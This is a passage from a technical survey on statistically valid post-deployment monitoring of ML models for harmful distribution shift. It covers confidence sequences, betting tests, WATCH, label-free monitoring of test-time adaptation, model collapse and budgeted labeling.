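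An obvious remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. Over 60 nights, each test would get about 0.08%. But monitoring continues indefinitely, so Podkopaev and Ramdas consider ways of dividing the allowance among infinitely many tests. If each test gets half the allowance of the one before, the margin of error never shrinks, however much data arrives. If the allowance falls in proportion to 1/i², where i is the number of the test, the margin does shrink, but by night 60 the test is allowed only about a 1 in 120,000 chance of a false alarm. Dividing the allowance is stricter than necessary when the tests use accumulating data, because it doesn't account for how much of that data they share.

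### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence solves the problem more efficiently. Let μ be an unknown average, such as the model's true error rate, and let C_t be the interval that engineers calculate for it after t cases. An ordinary 95% confidence interval satisfies

P(μ is in C_t) ≥ 95%, for every t,

while a confidence sequence satisfies

P(μ is in C_t for every t) ≥ 95%.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies the position of "for every t" as the key difference between the two guarantees. If the phrase comes before the probability, each interval has its own 5% chance of being wrong. If it comes inside the probability, there is a single 5% chance that any interval is ever wrong, so engineers can check the results after every case and stop whenever they like. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct sequences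 of intervals with this second guarantee that narrow toward zero width, without assuming a particular shape for the data's distribution.

The intervals have to be somewhat wider. For losses between 0 and 1 and a 5% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard one-sided bound, gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points after 1,000 cases. The corresponding confidence sequence gives a margin of about 5.7 points. Other sequences adapt to the variance of the data and are often much tighter.

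### Comparing current risk with baseline risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to test for harmful shift. Let ℓ_i be the model's loss on case i, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The running risk after t cases is the average expected loss so far,

R_t = (E[ℓ_1] + … + E[ℓ_t])/t.

Each case may come from a different distribution, so the data can keep drifting. The invariant, which is also the test's null hypothesis, is

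R_t ≤ R_baseline + ε for every t,

where ε is the tolerance. Engineers know neither risk exactly, so the test uses a bound on each:

1. Before release, they calculate an upper bound U on the baseline risk from held-out cases. It has a probability of at most α/2 of being too low.
2. As outcomes arrive, they calculate a lower bound L_t on the running risk from a confidence sequence. The probability that it is ever too high is also at most α/2.
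3. They raise an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε.

If the invariant holds, an alarm can occur only if U is below the true baseline risk or L_t is above the true running risk at some point. Each of these errors has probability at most α/2, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. With α at 5%, a healthy system would have at least a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm, however long it ran.

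The guarantee holds only if the loss is bounded. This rules out log loss, which click models usually train on, because it is infinite when a model gives zero probability to a click that happens. Engineers can instead use the Brier score, the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The cases must also be independent, which is only roughly true of clicks. True outcomes must arrive for at least some cases, though they may come late or in batches. The model has to stay the same, although researchers have extended the test to models that update themselves without outcomes.

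Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on the simulated classifier described earlier, which misclassifies 12.7% of cases when class 1 makes up 25% of them. They set the tolerance at five points. With 1,000 held-out cases, U was about 2.5 points above the true baseline risk, so the lower bound had to pass roughly

12.7% + 2.5% + 5% = 20.2%.

A shift that raises the error to 19% counts as harmful because it exceeds 17.7%, but this test would hardly ever detect it, however long it ran. A larger baseline sample would narrow the gap. If class 1 rises to 75% of cases, the error is 26%, and the simple sequence above needs just under 1,000 cases before its margin is small enough for an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas repeated the simulation 250 times for each of 20 class mixes and found that variance-adaptive bounds detected harmful shifts more often and with fewer cases.

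### Why a benign shift doesn't set off the alarm

The test uses only the losses, so the inputs can change completely without triggering an alarm if the losses stay about the same. In another experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas added three levels of artificial fog to photographs. Their model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and they had tuned it so that the set contained the true label at least 90% of the time. They counted a drop of more than five percentage points in this coverage as harmful. A human could see the fog at every level, but only the heaviest level consistently caused a harmful drop.

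The choice of loss still matters, because average loss can fall even as predictions become biased. Suppose a model predicts Monday's click rate in the Avazu log for every display, and still predicts that rate on Tuesday, when the actual rate is lower. Its average squared error drops from 0.149 to 0.130, because clicks are easier to predict when they are rarer. A test on squared error would show an improvement and miss that the predictions are now too high. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes the general trade-off, which is that a measure chosen to suit one kind of shift detects that kind quickly but may have almost no power against others. Engineers usually have to choose the measure before they know which shift will come.

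### A long good record delays the alarm

Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 900 cases and then jumps to 30%, and the alarm level is 15%. After k bad cases, the running risk is

(900 × 10% + k × 30%)/(900 + k),

which passes 15% only when k exceeds 300. This delay would occur even if engineers knew the true risk exactly, and estimating it from data takes longer still. The delay is also proportional to the length of the good period. At a constant rate of traffic, a model that has worked well for a year could fail for four months before its running risk passed 15%. If engineers repaired it after three months, the invariant would never have been violated at all.

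One remedy is to average only the latest cases. The true average over the last 100 cases passes 15% after 25 bad ones. But while the error rate is still 10%, 100 cases have a 4% chance of containing 16 or more errors. The 900 good cases contain nine separate windows of 100, so a monitor that compares the plain average with 15% has at least a 31% chance of a false alarm before the error rate rises. Longer windows give fewer false alarms but take longer to react.

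Change-point methods look for when the data changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a simple one, which starts a new copy of their test at every step and raises an alarm when any copy does. The copy that starts with the first bad case has no earlier good cases to offset the bad ones. However, each copy has its own chance α of a false alarm, so the single test's guarantee that a false alarm will probably never occur no longer holds. Instead, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 1/α steps. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* calls this average the monitor's "lifespan", after which someone has to reset it.

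| Method | False alarms while the error rate is 10% | Bad cases before the true average passes 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Running risk with a confidence sequence, α = 5% | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 300 |
| Plain average of the last 100 cases | At least a 31% chance within 900 cases | 25 |
| New test at every step, α = 0.005% | On average, none for at least 20,000 steps | 1 |

If each step covers an hour of data, 20,000 steps is about 2.3 years, which many engineers would accept. The third method also requires a lot of computation because the number of copies grows with every step.

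### Betting that the model will fail

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) limit the risk at each moment instead of the running average. The expected loss on the next case, given everything that has happened so far, must never exceed a fixed limit r. The cases don't have to be independent.

Their test is an imaginary betting game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each case that the model will make an error. After t cases, the wealth is

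M_t = [1 + λ_1(ℓ_1 − r)] × … × [1 + λ_t(ℓ_t − r)],

where λ_i is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier cases. With r = 15% and a bet of 1, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.85 and a right answer multiplies it by 0.85. If the error rate is exactly 15%, the average factor is

0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1,

so the game is fair. If the error rate is lower, the bettor loses money on average. If it is 30%, the wealth typically grows by about 7% per case and reaches 100 after about 65 cases.

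Engineers can use the wealth as an alarm because of Ville's inequality. In a fair or losing game, the probability of ever reaching c times the starting wealth is at most 1/c. Suppose a bettor starts with 1 and stops on reaching 100. If the chance of getting there were more than 1%, the bettor's average final wealth would be more than 1, which is impossible in a game that isn't favorable. An alarm set at 100 times the starting wealth therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, even if engineers check the wealth after every case.

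A monitor with this protection can still be fast and sensitive. In *Who Drifted*, a betting test gave false alarms on about 3% of streams and detected each of three kinds of drift in 97% of the streams in one dataset. A conventional detector, carefully calibrated in advance, also had few false alarms, but it detected the subtlest of these drifts in only 8% of streams.

A long good record can still delay an alarm. If the bettor bet 1 on each of the 900 good cases above, the wealth would typically fall to about 10⁻³³, and it would take more than 1,000 bad cases just to get back to 1. Timans and colleagues avoid this by betting nothing while the average past error is below the limit. But if that average covers all earlier cases, the bettor in this example doesn't start betting until 300 bad cases have passed. They therefore also try averaging over a sliding window. The guarantee still holds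 if the window only determines the size of the bets, because Ville's inequality allows any betting rule that uses only the past.

They tested this on an image classifier that flags unfamiliar pictures when its uncertainty passes a threshold. They gradually raised the share of unfamiliar pictures and monitored many possible thresholds. The error limit and the permitted false-alarm rate were both 10%. The table gives the average delay in steps and the share of thresholds whose false-alarm rate exceeded the permitted level.

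| Window | Delay, plain average | Thresholds over the permitted rate | Delay, betting | Thresholds over the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 408 | 4% | 563 | 0% |
| 200 steps | 180 | 4% | 355 | 0% |
| 50 steps | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |

The plain average has no confidence bound, so these figures don't show how Podkopaev and Ramdas's full test would perform. A process based on a similar bound also stayed within the permitted rate, but took more than 800 steps. On data from a ship's gas turbine, a window of 200 steps cut the betting test's delay from 1,416 steps to 419. The plain average with the same window took 293 steps and had no false alarms either, so the betting test's guarantee added about 126 steps of delay on this data.

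### Betting on how unusual each error is

A different kind of betting test needs no error limit, because it compares each new error with earlier ones. It first computes a conformal p-value, which is the share of all errors so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If two of 99 earlier errors are larger than the new one and the rest are smaller, the p-value is between 0.02 and 0.03. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

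A bettor who expects errors to grow can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − p for each new p-value p. This multiplier averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. If larger errors pushed every p-value below 0.5, the wealth would typically reach 100 after about 21 cases. The method is called a conformal test martingale because statisticians call the wealth in a fair game a martingale.

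Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such tests detect change whether or not it is harmful. They simulated a slow benign drift, in which the share of class 1 rose from 10% to 45%, and a slow harmful one, in which it rose from 50% to 85%. The wealth behaved similarly in both. When the test received only data from after a harmful shift, it detected nothing, because the bad cases all resembled one another. It usually missed the shift even when 100 normal cases came first. The wealth can also fall again after a long time, as the new conditions become normal.

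### Tolerating mild input shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts these tests so that mild changes in the inputs don't trigger an alarm. Suppose 20% of the patients in a hospital's reference data are young, and the model's error is smaller for every young patient than for any older one. The p-values of young patients all lie between 0.8 and 1. If the share of young patients rises to 40%, more than 20% of p-values fall in that range, so a bet on high p-values makes money and the standard test raises an alarm, although the average error has gone down.

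WATCH gives each reference case a weight,

w(x) = (frequency of input x now)/(frequency of x in the reference data).

Young patients get a weight of 40/20 = 2 and older ones 60/80 = 0.75. The young patients in the reference data then make up 40% of the total weight, so the p-values of new young patients spread from 0.6 to 1, and the p-values of all new patients are evenly distributed again. In practice nobody knows the true frequencies, so WATCH estimates the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish new inputs from old ones.

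A second betting test looks only at the inputs. When its wealth passes a threshold, the reweighting begins. Together, the two tests suggest a cause:

| Input test | Main test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild input shift, corrected by the weights |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Input shift too extreme to correct |
| Detects no change | Alarm | Concept drift |

The second diagnosis is the least certain, since concept drift at the same time as an input shift would give the same pattern.

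Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH's tolerance on medical spending data in which the inputs shifted after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The shift made prediction easier, but the standard test still raised an alarm. WATCH did not, and it narrowed the model's prediction ranges while still covering about 90% of outcomes. On brightened photographs, WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe of three levels of change.

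They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect concept drift, over 200 runs per dataset. Both methods were allowed a 1% probability of a false alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Part of this lead may come from WATCH's use of p-values, which reflect the size of each error. The other test recorded only whether the outcome fell outside the predicted range. When Prinster and colleagues compared change-point versions of both methods, with an average of at least 20,000 steps between false alarms, most of the difference disappeared. The delays were 102 and 111 cases for medical spending, 156 and 154 for bike rentals, and 143 and 193 for superconductors. WATCH was still much faster to compute, taking 0.9 seconds on the superconductor data compared with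 216 seconds for the other method.

The two methods test different invariants, however. WATCH has no tolerance ε, so although it tolerates mild input shifts, a small but lasting change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can eventually trigger an alarm, even if the change does little harm. Predictions that become more accurate than expected can also trigger one.

The first four versions of the WATCH paper also contained a theoretical error. They stated that weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of the data, provided the weights are right. Prinster and colleagues found that this was false while preparing the fifth version with help from the language model Claude Opus 5. In their counterexample with three observations, a bettor who looks at the second p-value can sometimes place a bet on the third with an expected gain of 8.3%, even though the null hypothesis is true.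 Ville's inequality doesn't apply to such a game. The corrected theorem holds only if each new case depends at most on which cases came before, not on their order. A simple input shift meets this condition, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

The theorem's guarantee does not hold exactly for the WATCH software. Once reweighting begins, the software compares every new case with the same reference set, which makes the p-values slightly dependent on each other. The guarantee would hold exactly if engineers drew a new reference set each time, or if the set were so large that the distribution of its errors matched the true one.

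A guarantee can be useless in practice if its assumptions fail. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied betting tests to real forecasts, where the assumptions did fail. Replacing the tests with a detector designed to control the average time to a false alarm didn't help, as the detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends reporting how often the deployed monitor raises an alarm on clean data, alongside any theoretical guarantee. It also found that the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage, and that none of the available methods includes a response that does only limited harm when an alarm is false.

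### Should hospitals have to run such tests?

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that monitoring with explicit error guarantees should be standard for predictive models in medicine. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They describe existing monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, so patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a problem.

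One proposal is to test first whether the data have changed and, if they have, whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a clinically chosen tolerance. A further test compares the joint distribution of patients' characteristics and the correctness of the predictions. It could reveal that errors have moved from one group of patients to another while overall accuracy stayed the same.

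Dolin and colleagues weigh three alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages | Their objections |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | The model can adapt with the next batch of data | It needs frequent outcomes, is hard to audit, and may follow noise |
| Bayesian change-point detection, which updates the probability of each possible date of change | It expresses uncertainty and can update quickly | It needs reliable prior assumptions, and doesn't show which part of the data changed |
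| Conformal tests | They need few assumptions about the distribution | Hospital data are seldom exchangeable, and the tests don't reveal the cause |

The objections to continual learning justify monitoring a system that updates itself, but they don't show that a hospital should freeze its model. WATCH partly answers the complaint that conformal tests can't reveal a cause. The complaint about exchangeability is fair, although the tests Dolin and colleagues prefer also assume independent cases within each period.

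Their own proposal doesn't fully solve the problem of repeated testing. They mention methods for controlling false alarms across many monitors, but most of the tests they list, such as the t-test, compare two samples of fixed size. A hospital that ran one of these at the 5% level every month for five years would run 60 tests and, if the samples were independent, would again have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

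They also suggest that the performance test is useful for showing that a model still works, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of this when there are few outcomes. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the tolerance is five points, and clinicians check 50 cases. Even if the hospital knows the original accuracy exactly, a test at the 5% level misses the drop about 81% of the time. To show that performance is adequate, the hospital would have to reverse the test and reject the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen too far. Timans and colleagues describe such a test, but its conclusion holds for future patients only if the distribution of the data stops changing.

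## What can be checked when true outcomes come late or never?

The tests in the previous section measure errors, so they need true outcomes for at least some cases. According to *Dual Learning Algorithm for Delayed Conversions* (2019), people usually click an ad within a few seconds of seeing it, but they can make a purchase hours or days after the click.

### Late outcomes and costly outcomes

Suppose a shop's model correctly predicts that 5% of clicks lead to a purchase. Of yesterday's 10,000 clicks, 500 will end in a purchase, but only 300 have done so by this morning. The log records the other 200 as failures, so the model appears to have a prediction bias of two percentage points, and a model trained on this log would learn a purchase rate of 3%. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) corrects the training by reweighting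 the examples. For monitoring, the simplest remedy is to wait a week before counting each click. The check then describes the system as it was a week ago, and a system that releases a new version every five hours has released more than 30 versions since then.

Other outcomes are expensive because an expert has to determine them, as often happens in medicine. Some can't be obtained early at any price. For example, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, monitor a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, and the outcome isn't known until the patient dies or the 14 days pass.

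### Two hospitals with identical scans

The error rate cannot be inferred from the inputs alone, because two situations with the same inputs can have different error rates. Suppose a simple model calls a patient ill whenever a scan shows a shadow. Shadows appear on 18% of scans at first, and later on 34% at both hospital A and hospital B. The table shows 1,000 invented patients in each situation.

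| | Originally | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, ill | 90 | 170 | 270 |
| Shadow, healthy | 90 | 170 | 70 |
| No shadow, ill | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| No shadow, healthy | 810 | 652 | 630 |
| Model's error rate | 10% | 17.8% | 10% |

Hospital A now treats older patients, who have more shadows of every kind, and half of the shadows still indicate illness. This is a covariate shift. At hospital B, an outbreak has tripled the number of ill patients, which is a label shift. With a tolerance of five points, only hospital A needs an alarm. But the scans and the model's outputs are the same at both hospitals, so a check that uses only these must give the same result at both.

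Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that perfect knowledge of the original distribution and the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on those inputs. Determining it also requires assumptions about the shift that fix P(y | x), the chance of each outcome given the input. Assuming a pure covariate shift or a pure label shift would be enough, but no one can tell from the inputs which has occurred. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that several sources of shift can occur together, and that an estimate that allows for only one may be inaccurate.

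In real data, similar changes in a model's inputs can also accompany opposite changes in its error rate. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, applied a model of Californians' incomes to Washington, DC, and South Dakota. The average inputs differed from California's by a similar amount in both places, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

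### Monitoring a model that changes at every step

Test-time adaptation makes the problem harder, because the model changes with every batch of inputs and no outcomes arrive at all. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to this case. Let p_0 be the original model and p_k the model after its k-th update. The invariant is

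[R_1(p_1) + … + R_t(p_t)]/t ≤ R_0(p_0) + ε for every t,

where R_k(p_k) is the risk of the k-th model on the data of its own step. The right-hand side always refers to the original model, so a bad update can't loosen the limit, as it would if engineers measured a new baseline after every retraining.

Since nobody can observe the errors, Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty as a proxy:

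u = 1 − (highest class probability).

If the model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and every other class less, u is 0.3. The monitor flags a case when u exceeds a threshold λ_k. When the risk is the share of wrong answers, it is always true that

error rate = flagged − flagged but right + unflagged but wrong,

where each term is a share of all cases. Only the flagged share is observable. The method therefore assumes that, on average over the steps so far,

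flagged but right now ≤ flagged but right originally + unflagged but wrong now.

Substituting this into the equation gives a lower bound on the error rate:

average error rate ≥ average flagged share − flagged but right originally.

Engineers can estimate the last term from labeled cases collected before release, so the bound needs no new outcomes. The monitor allows for sampling error with a confidence sequence and uses the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

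The invented figures below illustrate the assumption's effect and ignore sampling error. The original error rate is 20% and the tolerance is five percentage points, so the limit is 25%.

| Situation | Flagged | Flagged but right | Unflagged but wrong | True error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 22% | 8% | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Harder images | 40% | 10% | 7% | 37% | 32% |
| Unfamiliar but easy images | 40% | 28% | 4% | 16% | 32% |
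| Confident mistakes | 10% | 3% | 40% | 47% | 2% |

On the harder images, the assumption holds, since 10% is less than 8% + 7%, and the alarm is correct. On the unfamiliar but easy images, the assumption fails, since 28% is more than 8% + 4%, and the alarm is false. With confident mistakes, the assumption holds easily, but the bound is so low that the monitor raises no alarm. The assumption protects against false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor detects a failure.

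### Why the threshold has to move

A model's uncertainty is an awkward proxy for its error when the model trains itself to be less uncertain. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) adjust less than 1% of a model's weights to lower the entropy (uncertainty) of its predictions. This reduced the error on a benchmark of corrupted photographs to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a simpler correction. They note that putting all the probability on one class would minimize the entropy of a single prediction, and they try to prevent this by adjusting weights that affect the whole batch. But *ZeroSiam* (2025) reports that a model can still lower its entropy through shortcuts, such as inflating the scores from which it calculates its probabilities.

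Suppose a model with two classes gives its top answer a probability of 70%, so u is 0.30. If an update doubles all the scores, the probability rises to 84% and u falls to 0.16. A threshold of 0.20 no longer flags this case, so the lower bound on the error rate falls even though the model gives the same answers and makes the same errors as before.

Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new threshold after every update. They run the updated model on 1,000 labeled cases from the original data and pick the threshold that best separates its wrong answers from its right ones. The measure they maximize is

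F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts wrong answers that the threshold flags, FP right answers that it flags, and FN wrong answers that it misses. In the example the best threshold would move from 0.20 to about 0.06, and would flag the same cases as before. The spam filter whose engineers left its threshold at 0.8 needed the same kind of repair.

This takes a lot of computation. In the photograph experiments, the model had to process the 1,000 old images along with each batch of 32 new ones. Using only 100 labeled cases slightly delayed the detection of a gradual shift but otherwise made little difference. The labeled cases all come from the original data, so a new threshold corrects for changes in the model but not for changes in the world.

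### Results on photographs and satellite images

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with Tent and three other adaptation methods. They set the tolerance at five percentage points and allowed a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm, compared with 5% in most of the previous section's examples.

| Test data | Did the true error pass the limit? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, 1,000 classes | No | None |
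| The same kind of photographs with severe noise | Yes, at once | Within 25 steps |
| US school portraits from 1970–2013, with a model trained on 1930–1969 | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite images from 2015–2017, with a model trained on earlier years | No, although it rose steadily | None |

The monitor was fast when the damage was severe, since 25 steps of 32 photographs make 800 images. When the noise increased gradually, Tent kept the error below the limit for longer. In these gradual tests, the label-free bound stayed close to the one that Podkopaev and Ramdas's test would calculate from true outcomes. A simpler monitor that treated each value of u as the actual error missed the violation in all but one of them.

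The assumption mostly held for adapted models, with small violations early in some runs. It failed throughout for the unadapted model under severe noise. The method never changes the threshold of a model that doesn't update, so it suits adapting models better than fixed ones.

### How a model collapses onto one class

Adaptation can also cause model collapse, in which the model gives the same answer, or one of a few answers, whatever the input. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a skew that exists before adaptation starts. A shift in the data can push many images of one class across the model's decision boundary, where they lie among images of another class. Entropy minimization doesn't move the boundary and makes the model more confident about the whole mixed group. More borderline images then join the larger class, so the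 next update starts with a larger skew.

| Class and test data | True share | Predicted before adapting | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor, tissue images from hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Tumor, tissue images from hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Geyser, photographs in heavy fog | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The same procedure nearly corrected the skew at hospital 4 but left the model predicting no tumors at hospital 5. Nielen and colleagues call the skew "prediction bias", though they count predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities. Engineers can track the share of predictions in each class without knowing the true outcomes. They could pause adaptation if the model suddenly labeled a quarter of all photographs as geysers, whatever the cause. A drop in tumor predictions to 15% is harder to interpret, because another hospital might really have fewer tumors.

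Schirmer and colleagues deliberately caused a collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate (the size of each update) on slightly noisy photographs. They set the tolerance at 20 points so the noise alone would not trigger an alarm. After a few steps the model put every image in the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterward.

This success is surprising for a monitor based on the model's own confidence, but the labeled cases probably explain it. A collapsed model also gets nearly all of the original 1,000 labeled cases wrong, so the threshold with the highest F1 flags almost everything. Engineers could detect this kind of collapse more simply by measuring the updated model's error rate on those cases, but that check would miss an update that damaged the model only on the new kind of data.

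### Where the proxy fails

Uncertainty was a poor proxy when methods adapted only the model's last layer. Those methods rescale the layer at every update, so uncertainty at first differs little between easy and hard cases. The bound became so loose that the monitor raised no alarm under severe noise. Schirmer and colleagues got tighter bounds by using the distance between an image's internal representation and the typical representation of the nearest class.

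Schirmer and colleagues could tell which proxy was better because they had the true outcomes. An engineer without true outcomes can't make that comparison, and Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking their assumption requires a labeled stream. Their experiments support using the method on images similar to the ones they tested, but give little evidence about whether the assumption would hold for other data, such as patient records.

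Concept drift is a more basic problem. When the yarn shop raises its prices, a fixed model's uncertainty doesn't change, even though its predictions are now too high. Even without drift, the proxy is a poor choice for a click model because the monitor would only track the predicted click rate. If the predicted click probability is 15.3%, the more likely outcome is no click, with a probability of 84.7%, so u is also 15.3%.

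### An earlier method for fixed models

Schirmer and colleagues built on *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), which describes how to monitor a fixed model using a second model trained to estimate the first one's errors. Predicting where a model will fail can be easier than doing its job, for instance if it fails mainly on one group of people. The second model's estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as they usually rank large errors above small ones.

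Their assumption is stricter:

flagged but right now ≤ flagged but right originally.

It fails for the harder images in the earlier example, where 10% is more than 8%, although the alarm was correct. It held only about half the time in Amoukou and colleagues' own experiments, but the violations were often smaller than one percentage point.

They tested the method on US census data by training a model for each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applying it to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Using the estimated errors directly, without a threshold, detected 1% of the harmful shifts, and 19% of those alarms were false. They counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, so the 48% is better than it sounds.

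In Schirmer and colleagues' comparison, this older method was usually not sensitive enough for adapting models, and it raised a false alarm on ordinary photographs with one adapting model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method because they replaced its trained error estimator with the model's uncertainty.

Nguyen and colleagues instead use disagreement as a proxy. They generate many plausible variants of the model's last layer and raise an alarm if the variant that disagrees most with the original model disagrees unusually often. This also depends on assumptions about the shift, because variants can disagree about unfamiliar inputs even when the original model handles them perfectly. Amoukou and colleagues found that an older disagreement method, Detectron, detected at least 96% of harmful shifts in their larger samples, but about 60% of its alarms were false.

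### Keeping a frozen copy

Outcomes that arrive late can still mislead a monitor if the system also learns from them. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use, and adapt as the true values arrive. They used a betting test to monitor the same errors that drove the adaptation.

Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 true values, so their errors are strongly related and the test's guarantee doesn't apply. In a simulation with no real change, at most 3 of 60 runs should have raised an alarm on average. Only 2 or 3 did when each forecast had fresh outcomes, but 58 or 59 did when the outcomes overlapped. Checking only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in the simulation, but it meant far fewer checks.

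Adaptation also hid lasting changes. The system adjusted within 96 steps, and its errors then no longer revealed the change, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. If adaptation has solved the problem, a risk monitor should not raise an alarm. But engineers may still want to know that the world has changed, and the frozen copy also shows whether adapting is worthwhile. Here it usually wasn't, since the frozen model was more accurate in 29 of 30 comparisons with realistic delays in the outcomes.

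### What 200 labels a week can detect

When true outcomes are expensive but obtainable, engineers can pay for a random sample of them. This requires no assumption about how the data has shifted, and it can detect confident mistakes and concept drift. For example, if experts at a hospital check 200 random cases a week at ten minutes each, the work takes about 33 hours a week.

The expected number of errors is 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2. The table gives the chance of an alarm in any one week for two possible rules.

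| True error rate | Alarm at 28 errors or more | Alarm at 35 errors or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| 12% | 22% | 1.4% |
| 15% | 68% | 19% |
| 20% | 99% | 83% |

An alarm set at 28 errors a week would go off falsely about twice a year. An alarm set at 35 has only a 4% chance of any false alarm in a year, but it would take more than five weeks on average to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. With 200 labels a week, the hospital can therefore detect a doubling of the error rate almost immediately, but not a small increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in a single test at the 5% level, it would need about 1,470 labels, which would take more than seven weeks to collect. Increases within small groups are even harder to detect. A group with 5% of the patients supplies about ten labels a week, and if its error rate rose from 10%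 to 50%, the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points.

The sample has to be random. If experts check only the cases that doctors complain about, the error rate among those cases doesn't represent the rest. The same problem arises in a form of test-time adaptation that requests the true outcomes of a few cases and trains on them. According to *WISE-ATTA*, this can stabilize a model that would otherwise become unstable over a long stream. These outcomes can also be used for monitoring, but only if the system records each prediction before training on its outcome and doesn't select the cases by how useful they look for training.

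Unlabeled cases can make a small sample more precise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a second model to supply provisional outcomes, then corrects them with real ones. Suppose the deployed model appears to be wrong on 14% of a large unlabeled sample, judging by the provisional outcomes. On the cases that experts checked, its true error rate is 18%, but the provisional outcomes put it at 13%. The corrected estimate is

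14% + (18% − 13%) = 19%.

The second model can be poor without biasing the estimate, because the checked cases show how far off it is. The gain was modest in the paper's main image test, which had one labeled and 15 unlabeled cases per step. The average risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 using the labeled cases alone. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free method never raised an alarm in that test, though the deployed model was fixed, and their method is less suited to fixed models.

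### Using the inputs to decide when to buy outcomes

Labels bought at a steady rate can also arrive too slowly. If engineers check one case in every 100, a failure that begins just after a check goes unobserved for the next 99 cases. In the betting example from the previous section, where the error rate rose to 30% and the limit was 15%, an alarm took about 65 outcomes. At one label per 100 cases, the same alarm would take about 6,500 cases.

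It is better to start checking every case as soon as something looks wrong. But Cao proves that this can't remove the initial wait if the decision depends only on earlier labels. When the budget for normal operation is a share b of cases, the worst-case delay is at least about

(cases needed with every outcome) + 1/b,

or roughly 65 + 100 in this example. The formula is an approximation for very strict control of false alarms.

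Cao's method avoids the wait by monitoring the inputs, which can be observed without labeling. An input shift triggers intensive labeling, and only the labels can trigger an alarm. The method therefore doesn't have to assume that an input shift is harmful, and it could distinguish hospital A from hospital B once the labels arrived. A version that also monitors the label history covers concept drift, but it has to divide the labeling budget between the two triggers. The budget applies only under normal conditions. After a harmless input shift, the method can end up requesting nearly every label, so engineers also need a rule for when to stop.

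## Which guarantees hold for any sequence of data?

The tests in the last two sections assume, for example, that cases are independent or that a proxy keeps its relation to the true error. A system that corrects its output after every outcome can bound its long-run error without such assumptions. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* by Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the standard method, which the adaptive safety filter for the simulated car used.

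### Prediction sets and coverage

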